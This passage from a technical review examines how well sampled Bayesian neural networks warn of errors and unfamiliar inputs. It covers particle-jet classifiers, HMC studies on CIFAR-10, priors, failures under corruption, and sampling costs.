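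Misclassified jets would also tend to show a larger spread even if the disagreement contained no new information. The softmax function turns a difference in scores into a probability, which changes fastest near 50%. If the networks' score differences vary by up to half a point above or below zero, the probabilities range from 38% to 62%. The same variation around 99% gives a range of 98.4% to 99.4%, which is about 24 times narrower. Errors tend to be more common near 50%, so misclassified jets would tend to have a larger spread even if the sampled networks' scores varied equally for every jet.

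A user could get much the same warning from the average probability, or from a single network, as from the spread. To find out whether the spread adds information, one would have to compare risk-coverage curves for the spread and the average probability on the same jets, or check whether the spread still predicts errors among jets with the same average probability.

### How far the sampler's own noise sets the warning

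Another problem is that the spread grew with σ, the amount of random noise in each proposal, but hardly changed when the team varied λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10³. If the chain had converged, the spread should have depended on λ and hardly changed with σ.

The earlier example with one weight shows how such a pattern can arise. The Gibbs posterior has a standard deviation of 0.5 for λ = 2 and 0.05 for λ = 200, whatever the noise level s in the proposals. But if the chain accepts every proposal, its standard deviation is s/0.6, set by the balance between the noise and the pull of the gradient. Doubling s then doubles the spread, and λ has no effect. AdamMCMC rejects some proposals, so the comparison is only rough. A chain with a working acceptance test can also show a spread that grows with σ if it is too short to explore its target, because larger steps take it further in the same time.

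Either way, the sampler's noise probably affected how much the sampled networks disagreed, so their disagreement did not depend on the Gibbs posterior alone. This is an inference from the reported results, not one that Bieringer and colleagues make. They present the dependence on σ as an advantage, because a user can start at low noise, where the chain behaves like ordinary training with Adam, and raise σ until the networks stop overfitting and the uncertainty is as large as the user wants.

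Randomly disturbing the weights and watching which predictions change is a plausible way to build a detector, because it tests how sensitive each prediction is to the weights. The gradient counteracts weight changes that worsen the predictions for training jets, but not changes that affect only unfamiliar jets. The predictions for unfamiliar jets may well vary more as a result, even in a chain that is far from its posterior. Ranking jets by the spread of their predictions can therefore be useful even when the size of the spread has no Bayesian meaning.

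Raising σ too far harms classification. Between σ = 1 and σ = 7, classification got slightly worse as the spread grew. Above 7 it got clearly worse, mainly because the networks gave lower probabilities to real top-quark jets. Tuning σ on held-out jets shows whether the spread is suitable for jets of that kind, but reveals little about whether it suits other kinds.

### A classifier for other people's data

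Unfamiliar inputs are a practical concern when people use a network that others trained. For example, large physics collaborations use classifiers that need detailed detector data, which outsiders do not have and cannot easily simulate. *Classifier Surrogates* (Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2024) proposes publishing a second, smaller network that predicts the classifier's output from a few publicly available quantities. Other physicists could then apply this network to their own simulated collisions, including kinds that the collaboration never considered, so it has to indicate when an input is too unfamiliar for a reliable prediction.

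The team used a public classifier, the Particle Transformer, as a stand-in for a collaboration's internal one. Their surrogate receives a jet's true type and five measurements, including its energy, its momentum perpendicular to the beam and its number of particles. Many jets share the same five values but get different outputs from the original classifier, so the surrogate has to produce a distribution of outputs. It uses a continuous normalizing flow, a network that learns to move random draws from a bell curve until they are distributed like the original classifier's outputs.

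This design separates the two sources of uncertainty neatly. The width of the distribution from one flow reflects the information lost in going from the full jet to five numbers. The differences between flows with different sampled weights reflect epistemic uncertainty. To measure these differences for one jet, the team starts every flow from the same 1,000 random draws z_i and computes

δ = (1/1000) Σ_i [ max_k φ_k(z_i) − min_k φ_k(z_i) ]

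where φ_k(z_i) is the output of flow k. The score δ is the average gap between the highest and the lowest output.

The flow has only 31,617 weights. The team trained it on 4 million jets, then ran AdamMCMC from the trained weights for another 1,000 passes through the data. They compared AdamMCMC with mean-field variational inference, which fits a separate bell curve to each weight and ignores correlations between weights. The team drew 11 networks with each method. Both methods were well calibrated on 10,000 familiar jets, meaning that the original classifier's output fell below each predicted quantile about as often as it should. AdamMCMC's predictions were slightly more confident.

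To create unfamiliar inputs, the team took 1,000 test jets and added a constant to the momentum, the energy or the number of particles, one at a time, trying ten sizes of distortion. With AdamMCMC, δ increased with the distortion for all three. With variational inference, δ responded only to distortion of the number of particles.

In a rare direct comparison, the study also found that disagreement contained information that the predictions alone did not. The team computed how often each flow's outputs fell on the correct side of 0.5. This predicted accuracy should drop towards 50% as an input becomes meaningless. For top-quark jets with a distorted energy, it fell only when the distortion was large, while δ indicated the problem clearly. For background jets with a distorted number of particles, δ also reacted at smaller distortions than the predicted accuracy did.

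However, δ was also high on familiar jets in the region where top-quark and background jets have similar numbers of particles, although the training set contains plenty of jets there. The outputs vary widely in that region, so small differences between flows can probably produce large gaps in output. A threshold on δ would therefore reject many ambiguous but familiar jets along with the unfamiliar ones. AdamMCMC also gave higher values of δ overall than variational inference, so δ started from a higher level before rising with distortion.

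Bieringer and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty reliably indicates unknown inputs, but their test does not fully support this. The test changed one measurement and left the rest alone, which produces physically impossible jets. These may be easier to recognise than jets from a new physical process, whose measurements would be consistent with one another. The study did not test the detection of errors or include a deep ensemble for comparison. It again used AdamMCMC with batches, starting from one trained network, and the team acknowledges that the results still depended on this starting point.

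### Hundreds of networks from full-batch HMC

Shortcuts in the sampler make it hard to tell whether a weak result comes from the posterior or from the sampling. The best-known attempt to remove this doubt is *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), in which Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with gradients from all the training data and a proper acceptance test. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to true MCMC on a realistic classifier.

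The main network was a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a second network classified IMDB film reviews. The team replaced the ResNet's ReLU units with smooth ones, so that the simulated motion would be more accurate, and removed batch normalization, which makes the output for one training image depend on other images. They used no altered copies of the images and sampled at T = 1.

For CIFAR-10, each move of the chain required 70,248 gradient steps on 40,960 images and took about an hour on 512 specialised processors. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains of 290 moves each and discarded the first 50 from each chain, which left 720 networks. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for ordinary training. They offered HMC as a reference for judging other methods and explicitly not as a practical tool.

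Even these chains did not converge completely. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews, but it was very large for some individual weights. The chains seem to have agreed on most predictions while staying in different parts of weight space.

On CIFAR-10, the averaged HMC networks classified 89.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 83.4% for a single network and 88.5% for a deep ensemble of 50. Stochastic-gradient MCMC came very close to HMC, with 89.3% for SGLD and 89.6% for a version of SGHMC that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size. The single network was overconfident and had the worst calibration error. The other methods were somewhat underconfident and had calibration errors similar to one another.

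The methods had similar accuracy but did not make identical predictions. SGLD and the deep ensemble each chose the same label as HMC on 91.5% of the test images, somewhat less than the 94.0% on which one HMC chain agreed with the other two. Some predictions therefore depend on the chain even when HMC uses a very large amount of computation.

To test how well unfamiliar inputs could be detected, the team mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of a similar style but different classes, and from SVHN, which contains house numbers. The table gives the AUROC.

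| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| SVHN | 88.1% | 85.3% | 96.7% | 99.1% |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are detectors built for this task, and each uses a single network. ODIN adjusts the softmax temperature and slightly changes the input before computing the confidence. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the network's internal activations are from those typical of each class. HMC was slightly better than the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100. On the SVHN house numbers, it was nearly three points better than the ensemble but well behind both detectors.

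The study used the largest probability in the averaged prediction as its score, so these results do not test disagreement. It compared stochastic-gradient MCMC with HMC on accuracy, calibration and agreement, but not on unfamiliar images. It also did not measure how well this score separated wrong answers from right ones, although its calibration results suggest that errors were more common when confidence was low.

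The comparison with the deep ensemble is uncertain because it is unclear which ensemble produced the detection figures. An earlier draft of the paper reports the same figures but describes ten networks trained on all 50,000 images, while the later version describes 50 networks trained on the same 40,960 images as HMC. In the draft, SGLD and the ensemble matched HMC in accuracy and calibration, so HMC's lead in the later version may be partly due to the change in the other two methods' training data.

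The softmax confidence of single CIFAR-10 classifiers scored about 90% to 92% on the same house numbers. Those classifiers used different networks and training, so the gap does not show that sampling made detection worse. But 720 networks from one of the most careful samples available scored lower than an ordinary detector with a different network, so better sampling alone seems unlikely to be enough for this task.

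The HMC networks disagreed as the theory predicts. For some test images, a single chain alternated between networks that gave the true label a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that almost every sampled network may be overconfident while their average is not. If so, mutual information would be a natural score to try on the saved networks, and it might have given different detection results.

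The study is now a historical reference point. A ResNet-20 is tiny by current standards, and newer samplers such as pSMILE run on networks many times its size, although without an exact acceptance test. The study is also remembered for finding that the HMC average was less accurate on corrupted photographs than methods that need much less computation, which complicates its other results.

### Small training sets

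Epistemic uncertainty should matter most when data are scarce. A more recent paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compares both kinds of score in this setting. Raina and Schmah (2025) trained digit classifiers on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST examples and a photograph classifier on 5,000 CIFAR-10 examples. They used variational inference, not MCMC, and drew 500 networks from the fitted distribution for each score. They tested only the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

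The unfamiliar inputs for the digit classifiers were images of clothing, Japanese characters, handwritten characters from many alphabets, and letters in various typefaces. For the photograph classifier, they were house numbers, CIFAR-100 images, scenes and textures. The table gives each detector's AUROC averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets. The "largest average score" detector averages the networks' raw scores for each class, before the softmax, and uses the highest average.

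| Training data | One network, entropy | 500 networks, entropy of the average | 500 networks, mutual information | 500 networks, largest average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 46.8% | 85.8% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 73.3% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 93.5% |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 79.4% | 95.6% | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 90.5% | 91.2% | 68.7% | 92.6% |

On the digits, the Bayesian classifier was far better than the ordinary one at detecting unfamiliar inputs, especially with the smallest training set. With 500 training examples, the ordinary network had an average AUROC of 14.5%, which is worse than chance, because it was usually more confident about characters from other alphabets than about digits.

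Some of this advantage probably comes from better training. With 500 examples, the Bayesian classifier identified 92.6% of the digits correctly, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary one. Raina and Schmah tuned the prior, which protects against overfitting, and a less overfitted network tends to be a better detector even without averaging. A fairer test of sampling would compare the 500 sampled networks with one network trained under the same prior. At 5,000 examples, the accuracies were much closer, at 97.9% and 97.0%, but the AUROC gap was still 16 points, so accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the advantage.

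A high AUROC still left many false alarms. With 1,000 training digits, an entropy threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images would also have rejected an average of 30% of the familiar digits across the four datasets. The single network would have rejected 74%, and the best method in this setting 20%. That method compares an image's average raw scores with those of the nearest training images and adjusts for their classes.

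Raw scores have an advantage over probabilities because the softmax discards the scores' overall level. Scores of 12 and 2 give the same probabilities as scores of 5 and −5. If the highest score for a familiar image is usually around 12, a highest score of 5 suggests that the image is unfamiliar, but the probabilities would hide this. Averaging the raw scores over many networks improved this detector in every experiment, although the average does not measure how much the networks disagree.

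Mutual information, which does measure disagreement, was about as good as entropy on the digits. On the photographs, it was the worst of the nine scores that Raina and Schmah compared, and its AUROC of 56.4% on textures was barely better than chance. A threshold that caught 95% of the textures also rejected 55% of the familiar photographs. Together with the AUROC, this implies that the highest disagreement was, if anything, more common among familiar photographs than among textures.

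Raina and Schmah attribute the failure to the prior. They used a mixture of two bell curves for each weight in the digit experiment, and a single bell curve based on a network trained earlier on ImageNet in the photograph experiment. They suggest that the simpler prior could not represent enough uncertainty. But the experiments also differed in the network, the images and the use of earlier training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the prior. The variational approximation could also be the cause, because it fits one bell curve per weight around a single solution, and networks drawn from it may be too alike to disagree about a texture. Running MCMC with the same prior and photographs would help separate these explanations.

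## When does the method fail to warn?

The method relies on disagreement between sampled networks to reveal errors. If the networks all make the same mistake, their predictions look as reliable as correct ones.

### Errors that every network shares

A posterior distributes probability over the weight settings of one kind of network, on the assumption that some setting describes the data correctly. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that uncertainty about the weights does not include uncertainty about this assumption.

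Suppose the true function is x², the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Fitting straight lines gives a posterior centred near x − 1/6, which is wrong by 0.17 at x = 0. The sampled lines have a standard deviation there of 0.02 with 100 examples and 0.002 with 10,000. The error stays the same, so more data only concentrates the lines more tightly around a wrong value. Fisher and Marzouk describe this as "confidently wrong". A more flexible model, such as a large network, can follow the curve, but then many functions may fit the data, and which of them the posterior favours depends on the prior.

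Flexibility does not help if the labels are systematically wrong. If annotators label a random tenth of all 7s as 1s, the networks can learn to give a 7 a 10% probability of being a 1, which appears as aleatoric uncertainty. But if the annotators label every crossed 7 as a 1, the networks will learn that rule and agree on it. These predictions would count as correct on held-out examples labelled by the same people, so the calibration error and the AUROC would not reveal the problem either.

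A misleading shortcut in the training data can have a similar effect. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) altered the MNIST training digits so that ten pixels revealed the correct label, then tested the networks on digits without this cue. They sampled the Bayesian networks with full-batch HMC. The table shows the average log-likelihood per digit, and values closer to zero are better.

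| Method | Fully connected, accuracy | Fully connected, log-likelihood | Convolutional, accuracy | Convolutional, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.7% | −0.53 | 48.6% | −2.21 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 88.7% | −0.53 | 73.0% | −1.04 |
| HMC average | 90.8% | −0.60 | 64.3% | −1.33 |

The convolutional HMC average was 16 points more accurate than the single network, but it still misread more than a third of the digits and did worse than the deep ensemble. With fully connected networks, the HMC average was the most accurate but had the worst log-likelihood, so its probabilities were a poorer guide to its errors. The test did not measure disagreement.

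No sampler can correct a bias that all the candidate networks share. Comparing the networks with a different kind of model may expose a bias caused by their architecture. The user needs examples labelled by someone else to find a bias in the labels. Finding a shortcut that the networks have learned requires examples from a source where that shortcut is absent.

### Away from the data, the prior decides

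Disagreement among the sampled networks can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs only if the networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that Bayesian inference does not guarantee this. D'Angelo and Henning give a simple example in the longer follow-up. Suppose a model contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once a few observations have ruled out h, only g remains, so there is no disagreement even at inputs unlike any in the training data.

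Neural networks contain far more than two functions, so the question is which of them remain after training and how much they differ. To rule out bad sampling as an explanation, the team studied networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. If the random weights have suitably scaled variances, the prior over the functions of such a network is a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs for any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The covariance of the outputs at x and x′ is the kernel, k(x, x′). For a network that predicts a number with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the posterior variance of the function at x is exactly

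V(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

where X stands for the training inputs and K contains the kernel values for every pair of them. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the training data. The training labels do not appear in the formula. For a given kernel and noise level, the disagreement depends only on where the inputs are.

Some kernels make this work well. The squared exponential kernel,

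k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / (2l²))

gives every input the same prior variance, and the covariance between two outputs falls with the distance between the inputs. With a single training input at 0, l = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the posterior variance is 0.01 at the training input, 0.64 at a distance of 1, and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. With many training inputs, the second term resembles an estimate of how densely they lie around x, so the variance is high where data are scarce.

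The kernel of a ReLU network has neither property. Its prior variance grows with the length of the input vector, and D'Angelo and Henning found that its covariance did not behave like a measure of distance. The effect is clearest in a ReLU network without biases, where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Dimming an unfamiliar picture to a tenth of its brightness therefore reduces the networks' disagreement to a tenth, although the picture is no more familiar. For a completely black picture, with every pixel at zero, the networks all output zero and agree perfectly.

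In an experiment with two clusters of points in a plane, the squared exponential kernel gave low disagreement around the clusters and high disagreement elsewhere. With the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, disagreement matched the location of the data much less closely. HMC samples from networks of moderate width produced similar patterns, which suggests that the problem also affects finite networks.

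The team also used an infinitely wide ReLU network to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training examples per pair. Uncertainty was much higher for the most uncertain familiar test digit than for the least uncertain Fashion-MNIST picture. Because these pictures were chosen as extreme cases, the comparison shows that the two groups overlap but not by how much.

The prior over the weights also affects whether the method warns. In a one-dimensional regression sampled by HMC, two priors of different widths both gave good fits, but the sampled networks disagreed by very different amounts away from the data. A user who compared the two priors only on held-out data could not tell which gave suitable warnings.

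One remedy is to use a network whose kernel behaves more like the squared exponential. Networks with cosine units do this well for two-dimensional inputs, but the connection between uncertainty and data density probably weakens for high-dimensional inputs such as images. Another remedy is to fit the prior over the weights to a preferred prior over functions. Existing methods do this only on inputs the user chooses, which is a drawback when the goal is to detect inputs nobody anticipated.

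### Can a confident prediction about an unfamiliar input be right?

A prior that makes networks disagree about everything unfamiliar may also leave out useful knowledge. D'Angelo and Henning compared two priors on data from a periodic function. The squared exponential prior gave high uncertainty outside the range of the data. A prior that favoured periodic functions gave much lower uncertainty there because it continued the pattern. It also had about half the mean squared error on test data (0.014 compared with 0.029), although the errors varied a lot between runs.

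If the function really is periodic, the confident predictions outside the range are right. Disagreement then fails to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it hasn't missed any unreliable predictions. If the pattern stops where the data stop, the predictions will be just as confident but unreliable. Users therefore have to decide whether they want to detect unfamiliar inputs or unreliable predictions, and whether they trust their prior beyond the data.

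Disagreement does identify unfamiliar inputs in some cases. Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, trained networks to estimate the strength of a bright spot in small artificial images. The networks tended to disagree more about images that were poorly represented in the training data. Disagreement detected corrupted images about as sensitively as a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. The study used variational inference, and its test images had unusual noise or pictures from another dataset laid over them. Raina and Schmah also report that Bayesian methods detected unfamiliar inputs better than the corresponding deterministic ones, for both digits and photographs, although their new scores average the networks' outputs instead of measuring disagreement.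 These results are compatible with the argument of Henning and colleagues, who deny only that detection is automatic.

### Confidence far from the data

An earlier theoretical result is more favourable to Bayesian networks. Hein and colleagues proved that a single ReLU classifier becomes almost 100% confident when its input is multiplied by a large enough number. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a normal distribution over the weights can prevent this for a classifier with two labels.

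To see why, suppose that the weights of the last layer are random and the rest are fixed. For large α, a network's score is approximately α times a slope, which is normally distributed across the networks with mean m and standard deviation s. Each network becomes certain of one label as α grows, and the average probability approaches the share of networks with a positive slope:

Φ(m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is 84% if m = s and 99.9% if m = 3s. The average therefore stops short of 100%, but it can stop very close to it. In a 2021 sequel, the same team added a random component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data. Its standard deviation eventually outgrows the average score, which brings the probability down to 50%. This addition is itself a choice of prior, so the result supports the view that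 the prior decides what happens away from the data.

The workshop paper *BaCOUn* (Guénais, Vamvourellis and colleagues, 2020) explains why the limit can be so high, using classifiers with a posterior over the last layer only. If one class lies on the left of a plane and the other on the right, a roughly vertical boundary separates them. The posterior contains many slightly different vertical boundaries, and a point far to the right is on the same side of all of them. The networks would disagree about that point only if some boundaries enclosed the data, and ordinary training does not reward features that make such boundaries possible.

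Guénais and colleagues tested this by training a second classifier to recognise unfamiliar points from the learned features. It failed when the network had learned only the original classes, and succeeded when the network had also learned to identify unfamiliar points. To fix this, they generate artificial points around the edge of the training data, train the network to recognise them as an extra class, and then fit a Bayesian last layer to the resulting features. On a dataset of wines, the networks disagreed more about quality grades left out of training than about familiar ones. Dropout, which switches off random units and needs less computation, detected unfamiliar wines about as well. The artificial points teach the network what counts as unfamiliar, so the disagreement no longer comes from Bayesian inference alone.

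No one can test a detector on every kind of unfamiliar input, so D'Angelo and Henning suggest searching for inputs on which the networks agree and checking whether these inputs resemble the training data. If all the networks agreed on a picture of meaningless noise, for example, the detector would fail to warn about it, and tests on a few standard datasets might miss this failure.

### Changed conditions can make the average worse

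*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found a different problem when it applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of intensity. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Original images | Corrupted images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 points |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 points |
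| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 points |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 points |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 points |

HMC was the most accurate method on the original images and the least accurate on the corrupted ones. On the most heavily pixelated images, which people could still recognise, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single network.

Izmailov and colleagues traced much of the problem to weights that the training data do not determine. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so a weight attached to one of them is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the training loss. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this weight is the same as its prior, and each sampled network gets a random value for it. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would instead shrink it towards zero.

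The difference matters only when a corner pixel is nonzero. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 and 100 corner pixels take the value 1, they change the input to a hidden unit by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. In the network trained with the penalty, that input hardly changes.

Averaging over the sampled networks cancels these random changes in a linear model, but a ReLU unit replaces negative inputs with zero, so upward changes can have a larger effect than downward ones. For example, a unit with an input of −1 outputs zero, but adding random changes with a standard deviation of 1 to that input raises the average output to 0.08. Such shifts occur in many units at once and pass through the later layers.

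Always-black pixels are a special case of linear dependence. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in training, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. Noise that makes the pixels unequal then produces random changes in the network. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter all over an image, dependences within small patches have this effect. Noise breaks these dependences more readily than rotating or shifting an image does, so by this explanation it should do more harm, and it did in the experiments.

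Izmailov and colleagues also tested the explanation on MNIST. They added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least and, separately, along the 50 with the most variation. The HMC average was much less robust than the single network to the first kind of noise and about equally robust to the second.

### Did the uncertainty rise with the errors?

Losing accuracy would be less serious if the sampled networks disagreed more when it happened. They might, because each has different random weights on the corner pixels, so their predictions should spread out when those pixels light up. Neither study reports how well disagreement separated right from wrong answers on corrupted images, but both measured the quality of the averaged probabilities.

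The HMC average's probabilities did not reliably make up for its lost accuracy. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it had a better log-likelihood and calibration error than a single network on average, but at high intensities it was far worse than a deep ensemble on both. On the most intense pixelation and one type of noise, it was worse than even the single network. For the larger ResNet-20, the HMC average's log-likelihood at the highest intensity was slightly worse on average than the single network's.

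Izmailov and colleagues argue against simply withholding predictions on changed images, because a good measure of uncertainty should not lead a user to reject an image that is still easy to recognise. Withholding predictions may be less of a problem for a system that passes difficult cases to a person than for one that has to keep working in fog.

### A prior that follows the training images

To reduce the harm, Izmailov and colleagues propose the EmpCov prior for the weights of the first layer. It is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

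αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In a direction in which the training inputs never vary, Σ contributes nothing, and the prior variance is only ε. The sampled weights in that direction stay close to zero, much like those of a network trained with a penalty. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

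The prior improved accuracy under most corruptions, especially noise, and made the HMC average competitive with deep ensembles. But HMC remained less accurate than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network on MNIST gained little. The prior also did not help with the ten-pixel shortcut. In the fully connected network, it lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% because the shortcut pixels vary a lot in training and so receive large weights.

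Lowering the temperature had less consistent effects. At T = 0.01, HMC performed better with some kinds of noise, but on MNIST it performed worse with changed brightness and with added stripes.

The EmpCov prior may also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. A lit corner pixel is a sign that an image is unlike the training data, but the prior keeps that pixel from affecting the networks' output, so it can't trigger a warning. The published tests measure accuracy and calibration under corruption, not the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so it is unclear how much detection suffers in practice.

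The same mechanism helps to explain two findings about small training sets that appear to conflict. Smaller training sets have more directions in which the examples do not vary, and Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC can then be less accurate than a single network. But Raina and Schmah found that Bayesian networks trained on small sets were better at detecting unfamiliar images. Weights that the data do not determine can make predictions less accurate and still cause the sampled networks to disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

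### A chain that stays in one region

SGLD performed far better on the corrupted images than HMC did, although it samples the posterior less accurately. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* suggests that good results on corrupted data may even indicate a poor approximation to the posterior. A chain that has not moved far from small weights would avoid some of the random weights, but it would also miss networks in the posterior.

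When the MCMC chain misses some of the posterior's networks, the sampled predictions disagree too little. For example, if half the posterior's networks predict about 0.2 for some input and half about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group, the standard deviation over the whole posterior is about 0.30. A chain that never leaves one group would give 0.05, a sixth of the correct value, and its samples alone would not reveal the error.

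How often this happens depends on the sampler. In the full-batch HMC study, a single chain produced widely varying predictions, and two or three chains were only slightly better than one for the same total computation. On a plane through three samples from a single chain, the samples appeared to lie on three separate peaks of the posterior density. HMC is very unlikely to jump across a region of low density, so a path of higher density probably connects the samples through other dimensions. On a small regression problem with gaps in the data, two chains gave almost identical means and margins of error, and both margins widened in the gaps.

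These chains took thousands of gradient steps for every move, so the results are little evidence of how a short chain that takes small steps from a trained network would behave. The usual remedy for short chains is to run several from separate starting points, but they may all miss the same region.

### Larger networks may disagree less

Two studies from 2024 found that measured epistemic uncertainty can collapse in large networks, although one might expect these networks to disagree more because the data leave more of their weights undetermined. Fellaji and Pennerath, in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, report that the collapse sometimes also occurred when there was little training data, and that it made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Kirsch, in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, observed a similar collapse in networks ranging from simple ones to large image classifiers.

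Kirsch's explanation is that a wide network may act like an average of many smaller ones. Suppose that half of all small networks give a label a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.01. If each sampled network is one small network, the mutual information is 0.64 nats. If each is an average of 100 independent small networks, nearly all their probabilities are between 0.4 and 0.6, and the mutual information falls to about 0.005 nats. The average prediction is still 0.5, so the total entropy is still 0.69 nats. In this example the total entropy still gives a warning, but the usual split attributes nearly all of it to noise.

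Kirsch also found that splitting large networks into different sub-networks could recover some of the lost disagreement. A simpler precaution is to monitor both the mutual information and the entropy of the average prediction, but this does not help if the sub-networks agree on a wrong answer.

The spread of predictions doesn't have to collapse as a network grows. If a layer adds up H independent contributions with standard deviations proportional to 1/√H, the total has the same spread at every width. This is how the infinitely wide networks of D'Angelo and Henning can still disagree. If the standard deviations are proportional to 1/H, as in an average, the spread shrinks as the layer widens. In the experiments of Fisher and Marzouk, the variance of the predictions even grew as the network and the data grew together. Their posterior was exact, while the evidence for a collapse comes largely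 from ensembles and other approximations that take less computation. It is therefore unclear how much the collapse would affect well-sampled posteriors, but a warning threshold tuned on a small network may not suit a larger one.

### Inputs altered on purpose

An attacker can cause a wrong prediction by changing an input too slightly for a person to notice. The sampled networks have the same structure and learn from the same data, so a change that causes an error in one often causes an error in the others. They may then agree on the wrong answer, which keeps the disagreement score low.

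Researchers have disagreed about whether Bayesian networks resist deliberate changes to their inputs better than ordinary networks do. Izmailov and colleagues cite a proof by Carbone and colleagues that Bayesian networks resist gradient-based attacks in the limit of unlimited data and very large networks, but real networks do not reach that limit. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues found that even networks sampled by HMC were highly susceptible to attacks, and that attacks could also defeat methods that use uncertainty to detect altered inputs. Tests with random noise or unfamiliar photographs do not measure this risk, because nobody chose those inputs to keep the sampled networks in agreement.

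## Is sampling worth its cost beside cheaper methods?

Ordinary training produces one network, which the user stores once and runs once for each prediction. Sampling adds to all three stages, because the user has to run the chain, store N settings of the weights, and make N forward passes (runs of the input through a network) for each prediction. Methods that need less computation or storage avoid at least some of this, so sampling has to give better warnings to be worth the extra computation.

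### Where the cost arises

A sampler discards the networks from most steps of its chain. AdamMCMC ran 240,000 steps on the particle jets and kept ten networks, or one for every 24,000 steps. In a chain with an acceptance test, rejected proposals also use computation without moving the chain. If a chain accepts 60% of its proposals, 100,000 evaluations produce only 60,000 moves.

A network saved from the chain can still take less computation than one trained separately. The chain's 240,000 steps made 100 passes through the training jets, or ten passes for each of the ten saved networks. If ordinary training took 20 passes, ten separate networks would take 200. But networks from one chain tend to be more alike than separately trained ones, so their predictions may differ less.

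Storage becomes a serious problem for large networks. A network with 7 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 14 GB, so ten draws occupy 140 GB.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes each stored sample much smaller. It leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and adds a trainable product BA, where B and A are narrow matrices that share a small dimension r, the rank. As *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) explains, this reduces the number of trainable weights for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs from d_in × d_out to r(d_in + d_out). With 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 8, the number falls from 16.8 million to 65,536. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 4.2 million weights, or 8.4 MB, so ten sampled adapters add 84 MB to one 14 GB network.

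However, adapters do not reduce the computation needed for predictions. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes two ways to use a random adapter: merge its average into the original weights, which adds no computation but gives only one prediction, or draw several adapters and run the whole network once for each. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues timed several methods on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026). All the methods that averaged ten forward passes were much slower than a single network, and none was significantly faster than the others. Their peak memory use was about the same as a single network's, because the passes ran one after another.

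### What sampling costs for small networks

Results for MILE, the sampler that starts each chain from a separately trained network, give a rough idea of how long sampling now takes. These networks form a deep ensemble, so Sommer and colleagues could report how much time sampling added and how much it improved predictions. The table gives their results for small networks on six tabular datasets.

| Dataset | Training (minutes) | Added sampling (minutes) | Total relative to training | Ensemble error | MILE error |
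|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.62 | 0.84 | 2.4 | 0.309 | 0.206 |
| Bike sharing | 5.67 | 5.40 | 2.0 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| Concrete | 0.33 | 0.77 | 3.3 | 0.304 | 0.250 |
| Energy | 0.39 | 0.75 | 2.9 | 0.120 | 0.034 |
| Protein | 12.37 | 19.50 | 2.6 | 0.742 | 0.702 |
| Yacht | 0.16 | 0.64 | 5.0 | 0.081 | 0.033 |

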